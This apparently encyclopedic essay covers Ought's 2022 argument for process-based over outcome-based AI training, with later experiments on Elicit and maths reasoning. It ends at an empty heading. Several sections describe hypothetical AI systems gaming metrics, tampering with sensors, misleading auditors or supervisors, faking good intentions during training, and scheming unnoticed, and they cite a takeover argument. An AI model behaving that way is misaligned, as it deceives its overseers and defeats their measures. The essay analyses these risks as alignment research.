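# "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022)

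## What Stuhlmüller and Byun meant by process and outcome

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* is an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, the co-founders of a small nonprofit research lab called Ought. They published it in April 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for research on AI risk; Ought's copy is dated 6 April. Engineers usually train machine learning systems by rewarding them for good final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted engineers to build systems out of steps that people can understand and check, partly because many important questions have no results to learn from in time, and partly because a system that learns from results may learn to game the way they are measured.

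Stuhlmüller had worked on computational cognitive science at Stanford before starting Ought, and Byun had run growth at the lending company Upstart, according to Ought's team page. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which gave Ought $525,000 when the lab was new, wrote that Ought's mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". By late April 2022 Ought had eight staff and a single project, Elicit, a research assistant that used language models to find academic papers, answer questions about them and summarise their findings. About 1,500 people used it each month. The essay sets out the worldview behind Elicit, and a companion post published three days later, Ought's *Elicit*, describes the product.

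"There are almost no new ideas here," Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote, and they credited any exceptions mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had served on Ought's board in its early days and given it money. Uesato worked at DeepMind and published an experiment on the same distinction later that year. "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" reframes an old worry known as outer alignment, the difficulty of writing down a training objective that captures what people want. It sets that worry beside a different way of building systems. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuhlmüller and Byun complained that people working on alignment had given this alternative surprisingly little explicit attention.

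### The two definitions

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers run it on an example, score the output, and calculate how a slight change to each weight would have changed the score. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score and move on to the next example. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for, and engineers keep whatever combination of weights scores well.

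Stuhlmüller and Byun found the same pattern at other scales. Some engineers also automate the design of the network, trying many layouts and keeping those with the lowest error on data held back for this comparison. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a network so that it more often picks actions that earn high rewards. In each case, one overall signal shapes every part of the system. The essay defines outcome-based systems as those that rely on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results".

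A process-based system rests instead on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". This definition requires both that people have divided the work into parts they understand and that those parts receive feedback directly. A system can meet either requirement without the other. Engineers can divide a system into named parts but train them all on one final score, or they can grade every line of reasoning that a single undivided network writes.

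"Process supervision" now has three meanings, so it matters which one a later text is using. In most machine learning papers, it means step-level feedback, which labels or rewards each written reasoning step of one model. Some alignment researchers use it for approval-based feedback, which rewards an action for how good it looks to an overseer beforehand, regardless of what it later causes. Stuhlmüller and Byun meant the whole architecture, including decomposition.

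### Why MuZero counts as outcome-based

Their main example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. They chose it because it looks like the opposite. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three separately named functions:

- Representation turns the observations so far into an internal state: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
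- Dynamics takes a state and a candidate move and returns a predicted reward and the next state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- Prediction reads off, from any state, a distribution over moves and an estimate of how well the game will go: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

The program can apply the dynamics function repeatedly to search through predicted futures without access to the rules. It is natural to call that function a world model and to suppose that s₃ encodes the board three moves from now.

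Nothing in the training requires this, because no term in the error being minimised compares sₖ with a real board. For each imagined step, training minimises the errors in predicted reward, value and policy, with a penalty on large weights. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and the program can learn whatever internal rules make its planning accurate. Since all three functions learn jointly from the same errors, a change in what one of them puts into the state doesn't increase the error if the others adapt. Stuhlmüller and Byun concluded that the parts are just functions which, chained together, help predict good actions. Their account of the training is a little loose, since they describe the networks as directly maximising reward, whereas MuZero learns to match moves recommended by its own search and the results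 of play, but this doesn't affect their conclusion about the parts.

MuZero's internal states need not depict the game in a readable way, but they can, at least for simple boards. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns internal states back into pictures of the game. In Gomoku and in Go on a small board, the decoder reproduced the stones accurately for familiar positions. In the Atari game Breakout it lost the ball, and across all five games the pictures grew worse as the program predicted further ahead. To get these pictures, the researchers had to add a decoding term to the training objective. This pushes the states towards being decodable, so the result cannot establish how readable the ordinary program's states are. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He (2023) found a different limit,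 that the learned model is poor at evaluating unfamiliar ways of playing. That is roughly what one would expect, since the model was trained to be useful to the program's other components and not to describe the game accurately.

### Trust without a track record

Stuhlmüller and Byun think that if people don't judge a system by how well it has worked, their trust has to come from knowing why each part should do its job and why the parts together should do the whole job. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had ever unfolded such a telescope in space, because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists can't go back and see when the first stone tools were made, so they date them by reasoning about magnetic traces in the surrounding sediment.

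The telescope's engineers tested their modules, but they had no series of earlier telescopes whose successes and failures could serve as evidence. Stuhlmüller and Byun do not object to testing. A process-based system can use any amount of feedback on whether a part performs its local role.

The essay works through a smaller example, in which someone reviews the literature to find out whether iron supplements will help or harm them. Stuhlmüller and Byun list only the steps, but their definition implies a check and a form of feedback for each.

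| Step | What a person could check | Feedback the step could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefit, what would settle the decision | Whether this is the question they need answered | Corrections from the person asking |
| Search for candidate papers | Whether the papers found are relevant; missed papers are hard to notice | Relevance ratings; comparison with an expert's list |
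| Ask whether each study fits the question and a similar population | The abstract or methods section | A yes or no label |
| Ask whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials | The methods section | A yes or no label |
| Ask whether the risk of bias is acceptable and no glaring critique exists | Only partly, without training in the field | An expert's judgement, with reasons |
| Discard studies that fail any test | Fully, since it follows from the answers above | None needed beyond checking the rule |
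| Synthesise what remains into an answer | The summary against the surviving studies | Ratings or edits for accuracy |
| If nothing remains, relax the question and search again | Whether the looser question is still worth asking | Approval or a better suggestion |

The checks don't require anyone to learn whether the iron worked. One person feeling better after a month of tablets would be poor evidence that the review was sound. Some steps are easier to check than others. Checking a study-design label is nearly mechanical, but if the search misses the best trial, the later checks may not reveal it. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves called the procedure "far from a great process".

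Elicit's literature review chained together about ten subtasks of this sort, and one of them shows how local feedback helped. At the end of 2021 the team focused on the step in which a model reads an abstract and answers the user's question in one sentence. Given only a few examples, the language model GPT-3 often produced answers that were irrelevant or hard to understand. It also sometimes made up claims that the abstract did not support, even though the abstract contained everything it needed. Training it further on examples of the task made the answers more relevant but at first increased fabrication. Successive rounds with better data then reduced fabrication without loss of relevance, though Ought had still not eliminated it. The team could see these problems because it could check each answer against the abstract, whereas a fabricated claim would have been far harder to find in a finished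 review.

### Task decomposition as the fundamental problem

Process supervision depends on dividing work into steps that people can give feedback on. Stuhlmüller and Byun said "the fundamental problem" of process-based systems was reducing long tasks to short ones that are each meaningful independently, an idea known as factored cognition. People can demonstrate or grade a piece of work only if they can understand it in the time they have, and they can't grade a subtask alone if it makes sense only in light of many others.

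In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread that August, the team showed how far a question might be broken down. "Was this a double-blind study?" splits into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, then to which paragraphs discuss placebos, and finally to whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. A small model can answer that last question with a confidence level and the relevant phrases, and almost anyone can check the answer.

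Designers can divide tasks by hand, but that is slow, and each new kind of question needs a new plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed having the system do the planning as well: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." In the companion post, Ought sketched how Elicit might do this for the question of how caffeine affects longevity. The system would propose to retrieve the thousand most relevant papers, keep those published after 2015, and select the randomised trials in humans with at least a hundred participants. The researcher could then object, say by lowering the threshold or changing the collection of papers, before or after the system ran. A specialist would want to see a choice like the 2015 cut-off and might well reject it.

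This was a plan for future versions of Elicit, which did not work this way in April 2022. Ought also listed unsolved problems, including how finely to divide a task and how to keep small errors from accumulating over many steps. Correct answers to the placebo questions at every level would still be of little use if the first division had left out something important.

### Systems in between

Stuhlmüller and Byun described process and outcome as the ends of a spectrum and expected most real systems to fall in the middle. Their example of an AI adviser for business decisions shows what changes from one end to the other.

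At the outcome end of the spectrum, engineers train a MuZero-style network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, scoring it by business returns or another long-term measure. The network learns to recommend actions that look good in hindsight. If certain kinds of launches preceded high returns, it will recommend more of them, even if nobody can explain why they worked.

At the process end of the spectrum, the adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and the supervisor has AI tools to help examine each proposal thoroughly. Whether a launch counts as a good example depends on whether it made sense given the evidence at the time, not on whether it succeeded. This case depends much more on when the supervisor judges an action than on dividing the work into pieces, so it is the closest of the essay's examples to approval-based feedback.

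The mixed version also starts by imitating choices that people made in advance. But when several actions look about equally good to the supervisor, a model that predicts long-term results ("a black-box predictor" in Ought's copy) picks between them. How outcome-based this adviser is depends on how many such actions there are. The predictor decides very little if there are two near-identical options, but it could be making most of the decision if there are hundreds, including some that the supervisor only half understands.

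Question answering is a second example. Engineers can train one network to map questions directly to answers, or they can train separate networks to write search queries, pull extracts from the results and condense long answers, each trained independently on human demonstrations or feedback. Stuhlmüller and Byun placed WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, between these two approaches. They described it as learning search strategies from ratings of its final answers instead of imitating human searches.

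The model's training was more mixed than that. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions of people searching and reading. They then used human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores finished answers. Their best system made 64 attempts at each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68 per cent of the time. This system learned to search by imitation and used the outcome score only to choose among its answers, much like the mixed business adviser. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the final score, which is nearer to what the essay describes, but it helped less.

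Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that even the purest process-based design includes some outcome-based training, because each layer of a neural network uses whatever numbers make the whole network work well. The small model that looks for placebos in a paragraph is opaque in the same way as MuZero, but its job is narrower and a person can check it. The essay places Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services in the middle of the spectrum, because each service has a clear role in the larger system but is itself trained on outcomes. Ought called end-to-end training "ML's magic juice" and did not expect to avoid it entirely, but argued that using even a little less of it would help.

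## The argument of April 2022 and the objections in the comments

The case that Ought published for using less end-to-end training runs roughly as follows:

1. Outcome-based training does little for tasks whose results nobody can observe in time, so process-based systems would make AI more useful for long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research.
2. Powerful outcome-based systems will eventually game the measures that people train them on, and process-based systems may avoid this.
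3. Both approaches tend to entrench themselves, the outcome-based one much more so.
4. In 2022 it was still open which approach the most powerful systems would follow.
5. Researchers should therefore push towards process-based training now.

Someone who doubts that AI could take over can still accept the point about forecasting and policy. But the first two claims assume that people can divide important work into steps worth trusting, and most of the objections are about whether they can do this, or whether anyone would accept the disadvantages of doing it.

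### Tasks without results

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected AI to improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, designing toxic molecules and predicting what will happen in the next half hour. Engineers who want a model to persuade people in short conversations can run thousands of conversations in a day, record who changed their mind and adjust the model, but if they want it to predict what a vaccine will do over thirty years, they must wait thirty years for the first score. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to improve at least as fast at AI policy, institutional planning and alignment research. They called this aim differential capabilities, which means advancing AI faster at tasks that help the world handle AI than at other tasks.

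The contrast is sharpest for long forecasts. In alignment research, an experiment on an existing model may give a result within a week, although nobody can yet observe whether a method will control a system that doesn't exist. Companies learn something about their plans every quarter. Engineers could train on these early signs, but they would then be using a proxy for the real goal, which the second part of the argument warns about.

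Stuhlmüller and Byun claimed an advantage for process-based training here only on condition that people can reliably break such tasks down. In a separate discussion in 2022, Byun, who posts as jungofthewon, said that trading real-world examples for and against factorization would be endless and uninteresting, and that she would rather discuss how researchers should update on new results. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that real-world examples are by far the easiest evidence to get. He also argued that factorization could align AI only if people could factor the large majority of real cognitive problems. Ought's modest claim that some decomposition helps didn't require that much, but something close to it would be needed for process-based systems to do most of the world's important thinking.

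A tool for good reasoning may also help people whose aims are bad. In Ought's question-and-answer thread that August, Yonatan Cale, a software developer, asked why people couldn't use high-quality reasoning to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller answered that every tool can be used outside its main purpose, but that a reasoning assistant would probably help such projects less than tools made for them. He added that Ought could monitor and restrict use. Cale wasn't convinced, because he thought general reasoning was about as general a capability as anyone could build. Elsewhere Stuhlmüller said he wanted less careful people to use Elicit too, hoping they would notice more unintended consequences. Another forum user doubted this would be enough, because important actors rarely act even on risks they can foresee fairly well, such as pandemics. So the "differential" part of the argument depends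 partly on a guess about who will use the tools and what they will do with better advice.

### Measures that stop tracking what matters

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that training systems on observable results would become dangerous as the systems grew more capable. Nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them". Engineers instead use a substitute, such as an instrument reading or a user's rating, and no substitute fully separates things that seem good from things that are good. A weak system may be able to raise its score only by doing the job, but a stronger system has more options, and training favours whichever scores best. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that systems would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that was easier than doing the job.

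A business adviser trained on outcomes can raise reported returns by launching a good product or by misleading the auditors. If both produce the same figure, the training signal does not favour the launch.

The danger depends on how much a system can affect. A model that only labels abstracts has no access to anyone's accounts, but an adviser that controls a company's operations might. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagined a future where AI does most economically valuable work, much of it without human involvement, and they thought the transition might take two decades or five. In such an economy, AI systems could influence almost all of the measures used to judge them. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 that AI systems were not yet good at gaming people's metrics, but this is no longer true.

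In the August thread, Stuhlmüller connected this to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. He thought her argument depended on one assumption, that developers optimize the whole system on a feedback signal, usually human evaluations. Developers can't use such a signal to tell a system with the right intentions from one that is faking them during training. He thought her conclusion would no longer follow if developers didn't train systems that way.

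### Safety by construction

Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed instead that people understand the role of each component and build it based on an argument that it will fill that role well. They called this "safety by construction". People wouldn't have to inspect every component, because they could rely on a builder whose behaviour they already understood, presumably another AI system. They could then extend their trust from a few well-understood systems to much larger ones, although a mistake about an early builder would affect everything it built. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote only that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode", which is weaker than the guarantee the phrase "safety by construction" suggests.

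The approach is closely related to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in that field, such as Chris Olah, usually start with a finished network and try to work out what its parts compute. Stuhlmüller proposed starting with smaller models that people know are doing the right thing and composing them into larger systems, which he called "interpretability-by-construction". Ought considered its approach complementary to both interpretability and research on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for ways to draw out information that a model contains. People have to depend less on those two kinds of research when less of the work takes place inside opaque networks.

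Ought also intended decomposition to reduce the risk of inner alignment failure, in which a model ends up pursuing something other than the objective its developers trained it on. It thought this failure was most likely when a model could build up extensive hidden knowledge, comparable to whole new branches of science that people can't follow, and was less worried about a model that had a few facts its overseers lacked. A component that receives one paragraph, performs a limited amount of computation and passes on a short answer has little opportunity to develop extensive hidden knowledge and no obvious place to store it.

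This protection depends on the components being small. In an earlier comment, Byun described GPT-3 as "a generalist by default" that Ought had to turn into a specialist. A large general model given a small task still contains everything else it has learned. Limiting its text and time makes elaborate hidden planning harder, but people still can't see why it gives a particular answer.

The components must also exchange little information that people can't read. Ought's components could communicate in ordinary text, which helps as long as the words keep their ordinary meaning.

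Finally, a supervisor has to be able to judge each step. The supervisor's approval is itself a measure, so a component can learn to produce steps that look better than they are. If the supervisor approves a step in advance and the score doesn't depend on a later sensor reading, a system gains nothing by tampering with the sensor, but it can still gain by misleading the supervisor. Short, well-defined tasks make that harder, provided the supervisor knows what a good answer looks like. Steven Byrnes later examined the approval-based version separately in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023).

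Cale raised a similar worry in the August thread, that the components might themselves be misaligned. Stuhlmüller answered that smaller models were less likely to scheme unnoticed and easier for interpretability researchers to study. Well-specified tasks would also make it easier to collect plenty of feedback on the kinds of input a component would receive, and to search deliberately for its failures. Cale also worried that the whole collection might become extremely effective at something its users hadn't intended. Small, honest components don't rule this out, because accurate literature searches, cost estimates and schedules can serve a bad plan. The safety of the whole therefore depends on whether someone understands and checks the plan that combines them.

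Ought did not rely on Elicit being only an adviser. Stuhlmüller said that for very advanced AI there isn't much difference between giving advice and taking actions. An AI whose advice people routinely follow has much the same influence as one that acts directly.

### Why the two arguments meet

People sometimes asked whether Ought was working on useful reasoning tools or on preventing catastrophe. Stuhlmüller and Byun answered that these would be the same project in the long run. If developers know only how to build outcome-based systems, they may be unable to use AI for most tasks they care about, because they can't adequately measure success. Or they may train highly effective systems on inadequate measures and risk disaster. A reliable way to supervise reasoning would solve both problems.

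Developers might also improve the measures. Ivan Vendrov, who wrote the two most substantial objections in the thread, thought people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome than to improve complicated modules. He wasn't persuaded that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. If he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but he expected it to be easier to generate such inputs automatically for the learned system, and so to guard against them.

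A person can inspect ten subtasks in a literature review, but with ten thousand, each may make sense while nobody can follow how they interact. This is a serious problem for the idea that people can understand a whole process if they can understand each part. By contrast, anyone who knows that MuZero was trained to win at Go can predict a good deal about how it will behave in a game without understanding its internal states.

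But the prediction is reliable mainly in familiar conditions, and it is more about the score than how the system gets it. We can predict from the business adviser's training that it will try to raise reported returns. It is harder to predict whether it will do this through better products or false accounts, which is what matters for safety. Better measures would help, but we would still have to wait thirty years for the results of a thirty-year forecast. Vendrov's objection is therefore strongest for tasks with clear outcomes and limited scope, and much weaker for the tasks Ought cared about most.

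Another commenter on Ought's essay objected that people don't have the right processes to prescribe. The commenter argued that models should ultimately work out their own ways of doing things, and that a fixed procedure could limit their creativity. Supervising process properly, on this view, would require a perfect account of how a model should carry out each task. The account doesn't need to be perfect, because a rough procedure can still be useful and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted systems to propose their own decompositions. But someone still has to judge those proposals. In a young field such as alignment research, experts disagree about what good work looks like, so the fields that most lack outcomes may also most lack good processes.

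The same commenter was interested in combining the two approaches and suggested the brain as a model, with local changes to connections that also serve some global objective. A brain may well learn this way, but a part that learns from local signals need not have a role that people can understand, and Ought wanted both local signals and understandable roles.

A third reader compared the approach to Six Sigma, a method for improving manufacturing quality by measuring and controlling production processes. Six Sigma shows that attention to process can work very well, but factories can also count defective products to find out whether a change to the process helped. Ought proposed relying on process where that check is missing or comes decades late.

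### Why end-to-end training is hard to resist

Even if process-based systems are safer, people may not build them. Stuhlmüller and Byun called both process-based and outcome-based approaches attractors, meaning ways of building systems that are hard to leave once adopted. They thought end-to-end training could almost always improve a system "at least according to any one metric".

Suppose one component takes extracts from papers and has weights *a*, while another turns the extracts into answers and has weights *b*. Let L(*a*, *b*) be the error in the final answers on some chosen metric. Engineers who train the parts separately arrive at particular weights, *a*\* and *b*\*. Engineers who train them together can choose any pair of weights, including that one, so the lowest error available to them can't be higher:

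min L(*a*, *b*) ≤ L(*a*\*, *b*\*)

Training doesn't always find the minimum, and a lower error on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Still, a team that cares about a single metric has an ongoing reason to train the parts together.

The parts then start to lose their intended roles. If users prefer confident answers, joint training may teach the extractor to leave out a paper's caveats, because the second component then writes answers that users rate more highly. The extractor's output still looks like a summary of the evidence, but it now serves to raise the final rating, and a person who checks it as a summary may miss this. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure of this kind on most digital systems, though less if process-based systems became competitive.

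They also described how an advanced process-based system might protect itself:

1. One component suggests each action and gives reasons for it.
2. At some point it suggests changing some weights because this improves overall results, although the change would make the system less modular and harder to interpret.
3. Another component examines the suggestion and the reasons before the system acts on them.
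4. This evaluator weighs the costs and benefits and rejects the change, because it would violate a rule that each component must have a clear role independent of the overall objective.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this attractor looked much narrower than the outcome-based one. The story applies only to individual systems, so it would not stop a competitor from building a different kind. It also assumes a fairly clear line between components with a clear role and components without one. In practice, a system might cross that line through many small changes, none bad enough to reject. The last step is also ambiguous. If the evaluator weighs costs and benefits, a large enough gain could justify breaking the rule, but if the rule is absolute, somebody has to decide in advance to give up those gains.

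Vendrov agreed that such a rule would keep a system process-based, but asked why the people maintaining the system would add it when they faced strong pressure to optimize for results. The system's ability to regulate itself depends on its owners choosing to add the rule, and the four steps give them no reason to do so.

One reply in the thread suggested that a system optimized only for results in its training environment may behave badly in new conditions, and that maintainers would worry about this even if they ignored catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm other people. This gives a company a commercial motive to understand its system. But it may not justify a permanent ban on joint training, since the company could respond to failures by collecting more data or testing more widely.

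Vendrov thought process-based systems were more likely to win because their parts can be reused. Someone building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into torques, the turning forces at the joints, or connect a general vision network to a general action network through a common way of representing objects. The general networks could be used in many products, which would spread out the cost of training them.

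Suppose training a separate end-to-end network for each product costs E. The general networks cost G to train once, plus a smaller amount c to adapt to each product. For *n* products, the modular approach is cheaper when G + *n*c < *n*E, or *n* > G/(E − c). Vendrov added that this holds at least while training costs more than running the models. If the modular system needs more computation per use, heavy use could cancel the saving.

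This gives companies a reason to keep at least one boundary readable and stable. If many products depend on the same representation of objects, no team can change its meaning to improve one robot without causing trouble for the others. Such reuse can make an industry modular, but it doesn't make the networks on either side of the boundary small or understandable. Vendrov noted that in language processing nobody outside the big companies trained models from scratch, and he wasn't sure whether models adapted from the big companies' models would have the safety properties of process-based or outcome-based systems.

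Neither author appears to have answered Vendrov. Byun's one comment in the thread thanked the reader who had mentioned Six Sigma. That August a member of Ought's team addressed the question of motive, though not in reply to Vendrov, and wrote that the field lacked "safety attractors", approaches both safer than the current ones and able to compete with them. Ought hoped to prove with Elicit that such an approach was possible, and hoped others would adopt it out of self-interest. This plan is much closer to Vendrov's view than the self-regulating system is, because its success depends on building something people would choose anyway.

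Ought didn't know how often that would be possible. In the same thread, Stuhlmüller said that using larger models might be the best way to solve some product problems, and that he sometimes worried about applying decomposition too readily. Part of the research was to find out where decomposition was useful, competitive or necessary.

### The race as Ought saw it in 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were ahead, because most of the world's software used little machine learning, and where it did, the learned parts usually performed small, fairly interpretable steps such as ranking or recommendation. This description fits the software already in use better than the most advanced AI research. It also fits poorly with their worry about systems that keep people engaged with videos, because a recommender can have a clear place in a larger program and still learn to hold people's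 attention by whatever means work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun found the history of machine learning less encouraging, and described it as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". The term "bitter lesson" comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who had argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced their early, more structured systems with end-to-end ones. The structured systems were much worse on standard benchmarks, and Stuhlmüller and Byun said that nobody knew how to make them competitive. OpenAI and DeepMind had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought these labs also had a research aesthetic that favoured outcomes, even where this worked worse.

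This is strong evidence about tasks that have benchmarks, but weaker evidence about thirty-year forecasts or new policies, because researchers can build a benchmark only when they can score results. It does suggest that developers will get used to end-to-end methods on measurable tasks and then apply them to everything else, using whatever measures they can find.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought good results from process-based feedback could still change research habits, and that new norms or laws, perhaps like existing rules on algorithmic transparency, might help. They wrote that "we're likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimization, around the time AI becomes transformative. But even a small amount of outcome-based optimization can matter a great deal if it determines the most important choices, and a few powerful outcome-based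 systems could be dangerous even if most systems were process-based.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would see the advantages of supervising process and probably switch for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how. That is a good reason to start the research early, even for someone who expects outcome-based systems to win at first. But people would have to see the trouble, and a system that games its measures may look successful for some time. The expectation also fits poorly with their claim that outcome-based systems are especially hard to abandon. If lock-in is as strong as they feared, people may not switch even when an alternative is ready.

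## First experiments and a narrower reading, 2022 to 2023

Ought had argued for process-based systems mostly from examples. Between November 2022 and May 2023, researchers at DeepMind, Ought and OpenAI published experiments, all on language models far weaker than those of 2026. DeepMind and OpenAI gave feedback on the steps that a single model wrote, while only Ought divided the work among separate components. Meanwhile, Holden Karnofsky had begun using the phrase in a narrower sense, which led to a long dispute about what supervising a process could achieve.

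### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) cited Ought's essay and ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each problem comes with a solution written by a person and has a whole-number answer that a program can check.

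For the outcome-based version, the researchers put five worked examples in the model's prompt and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained the model on the solutions that ended in the right number, regardless of the steps, and repeated this several times. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers took the most common answer.

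The outcome-trained model got 23.5 per cent of final answers wrong, and the imitating model 22.3 per cent. Training the outcome-trained model required only the final number for each problem, while training the imitating model required a full written solution. Outcome feedback was therefore the better choice if only the answer matters.

The researchers also asked human raters to look for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer, since an automatic check can't catch these. The raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8 per cent of the outcome-trained model's correct answers, against 11.4 per cent for the imitating model. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. Both raters saw a mistake in 7.9 and 4.8 per cent of the answers, respectively, and at least one did in 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The imitating model did better on both counts, but the size of the gap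 is uncertain.

In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day and 6 × 2 = 12 in two days. The outcome-trained model did this arithmetic and answered 12, but it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". The researchers picked this example because it was bad, but the training did not reward the model for writing sentences that made sense. Ought's plan for readable components depends on words keeping their ordinary meaning, and in this example they had already begun to lose it in children's arithmetic.

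The researchers then trained two reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. The first learned only from final answers and estimated, after each step, whether the solution would reach the correct answer. The second learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, and it estimated whether the steps so far were correct.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers (range) |
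|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| From its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| From human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| From human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
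| From its own solutions that the outcome-trained reward model scored highest | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

The surprise was how well the outcome-trained reward model could judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, and with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the whole answer internally. When they trained the model on solutions that this reward model scored highly, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent, although nobody had labelled a single step. This is awkward for Ought's argument, because it suggests that feedback on results can sometimes produce a fairly good judge of reasoning. (The comparison between the two reward models isn't a clean one, since the researchers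 had so few step labels that they started the step-trained model from the outcome-trained one.)

The researchers doubted that the result would carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model trained to predict right answers can improve its predictions by detecting wrong steps. But an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere, which is close to Ought's view.

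### Ought's test of decomposition

Ought's team, including Stuhlmüller and Byun, tried out the essay's main idea on Elicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for improving a program that calls a language model many times. A developer starts by dividing the task in a very simple way and runs the program on papers whose right answers are already known. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks for the subtask that failed, improves it or divides it further, and runs the program again.

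The team built ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, to find the failures. It records every call in such a program, with its prompt and reply, and displays the calls as a tree in which the developer can open any of them. If Elicit names the wrong placebo, for example, the developer can see whether it picked the wrong passage or misread the right one.

Elicit's existing method ranked the paragraphs of a paper by relevance and gave the top one to a version of GPT-3. It correctly determined whether a trial had used a placebo in 71 per cent of 48 trials. In all 14 errors it missed a placebo, because the ranking had not found the clearest passage on the subject. The team therefore added two lines of reasoning. One listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group, as team members did when reading such papers. The other asked the same simple question about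 every paragraph and combined the answers.

Accuracy rose to 98 per cent. From the traces, the developers found that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph questions and very little from the reasoning about groups. They could see this only because the steps were separate. The finding is also a warning, because the step that looked most like good human reasoning hardly helped.

A crude program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent, getting only two fewer trials right than the decomposition. The decomposition helped more with describing the placebo, where it raised accuracy from 25 to 65 per cent. On that task, keyword search scored 10 per cent and fitting the paper into one prompt scored 30. But the test had only 20 trials, so the improvement was from 5 correct descriptions to 13.

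The team also extracted how well participants had kept to their treatment, and accuracy on 135 trial groups rose from 53 to 70 per cent. The starting point was weak, because the papers gave no such information for 79 of the groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would presumably have scored about 59 per cent. When the team adapted the method to questions about papers on language processing, accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent, which is better evidence that the approach could be useful outside medicine.

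Reppert and colleagues wrote that "we always have access to the correct answer". The developers did not train the components together on the final score, but they used it to decide what to repair and whether a repair had worked. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can inspect and improve a decomposed system. It provides little evidence about thirty-year forecasts, where developers would have no correct answers to guide repairs.

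The team thought process supervision was ahead at the time because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise", a blunter prediction than anything in the 2022 essay. Their own results gave some support for this, since most of their decompositions worked by helping a model make better use of a long paper, and that advantage would shrink as models became better at reading long texts unaided. They hoped models would eventually run the repair loop themselves.

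### Step-level feedback on harder mathematics

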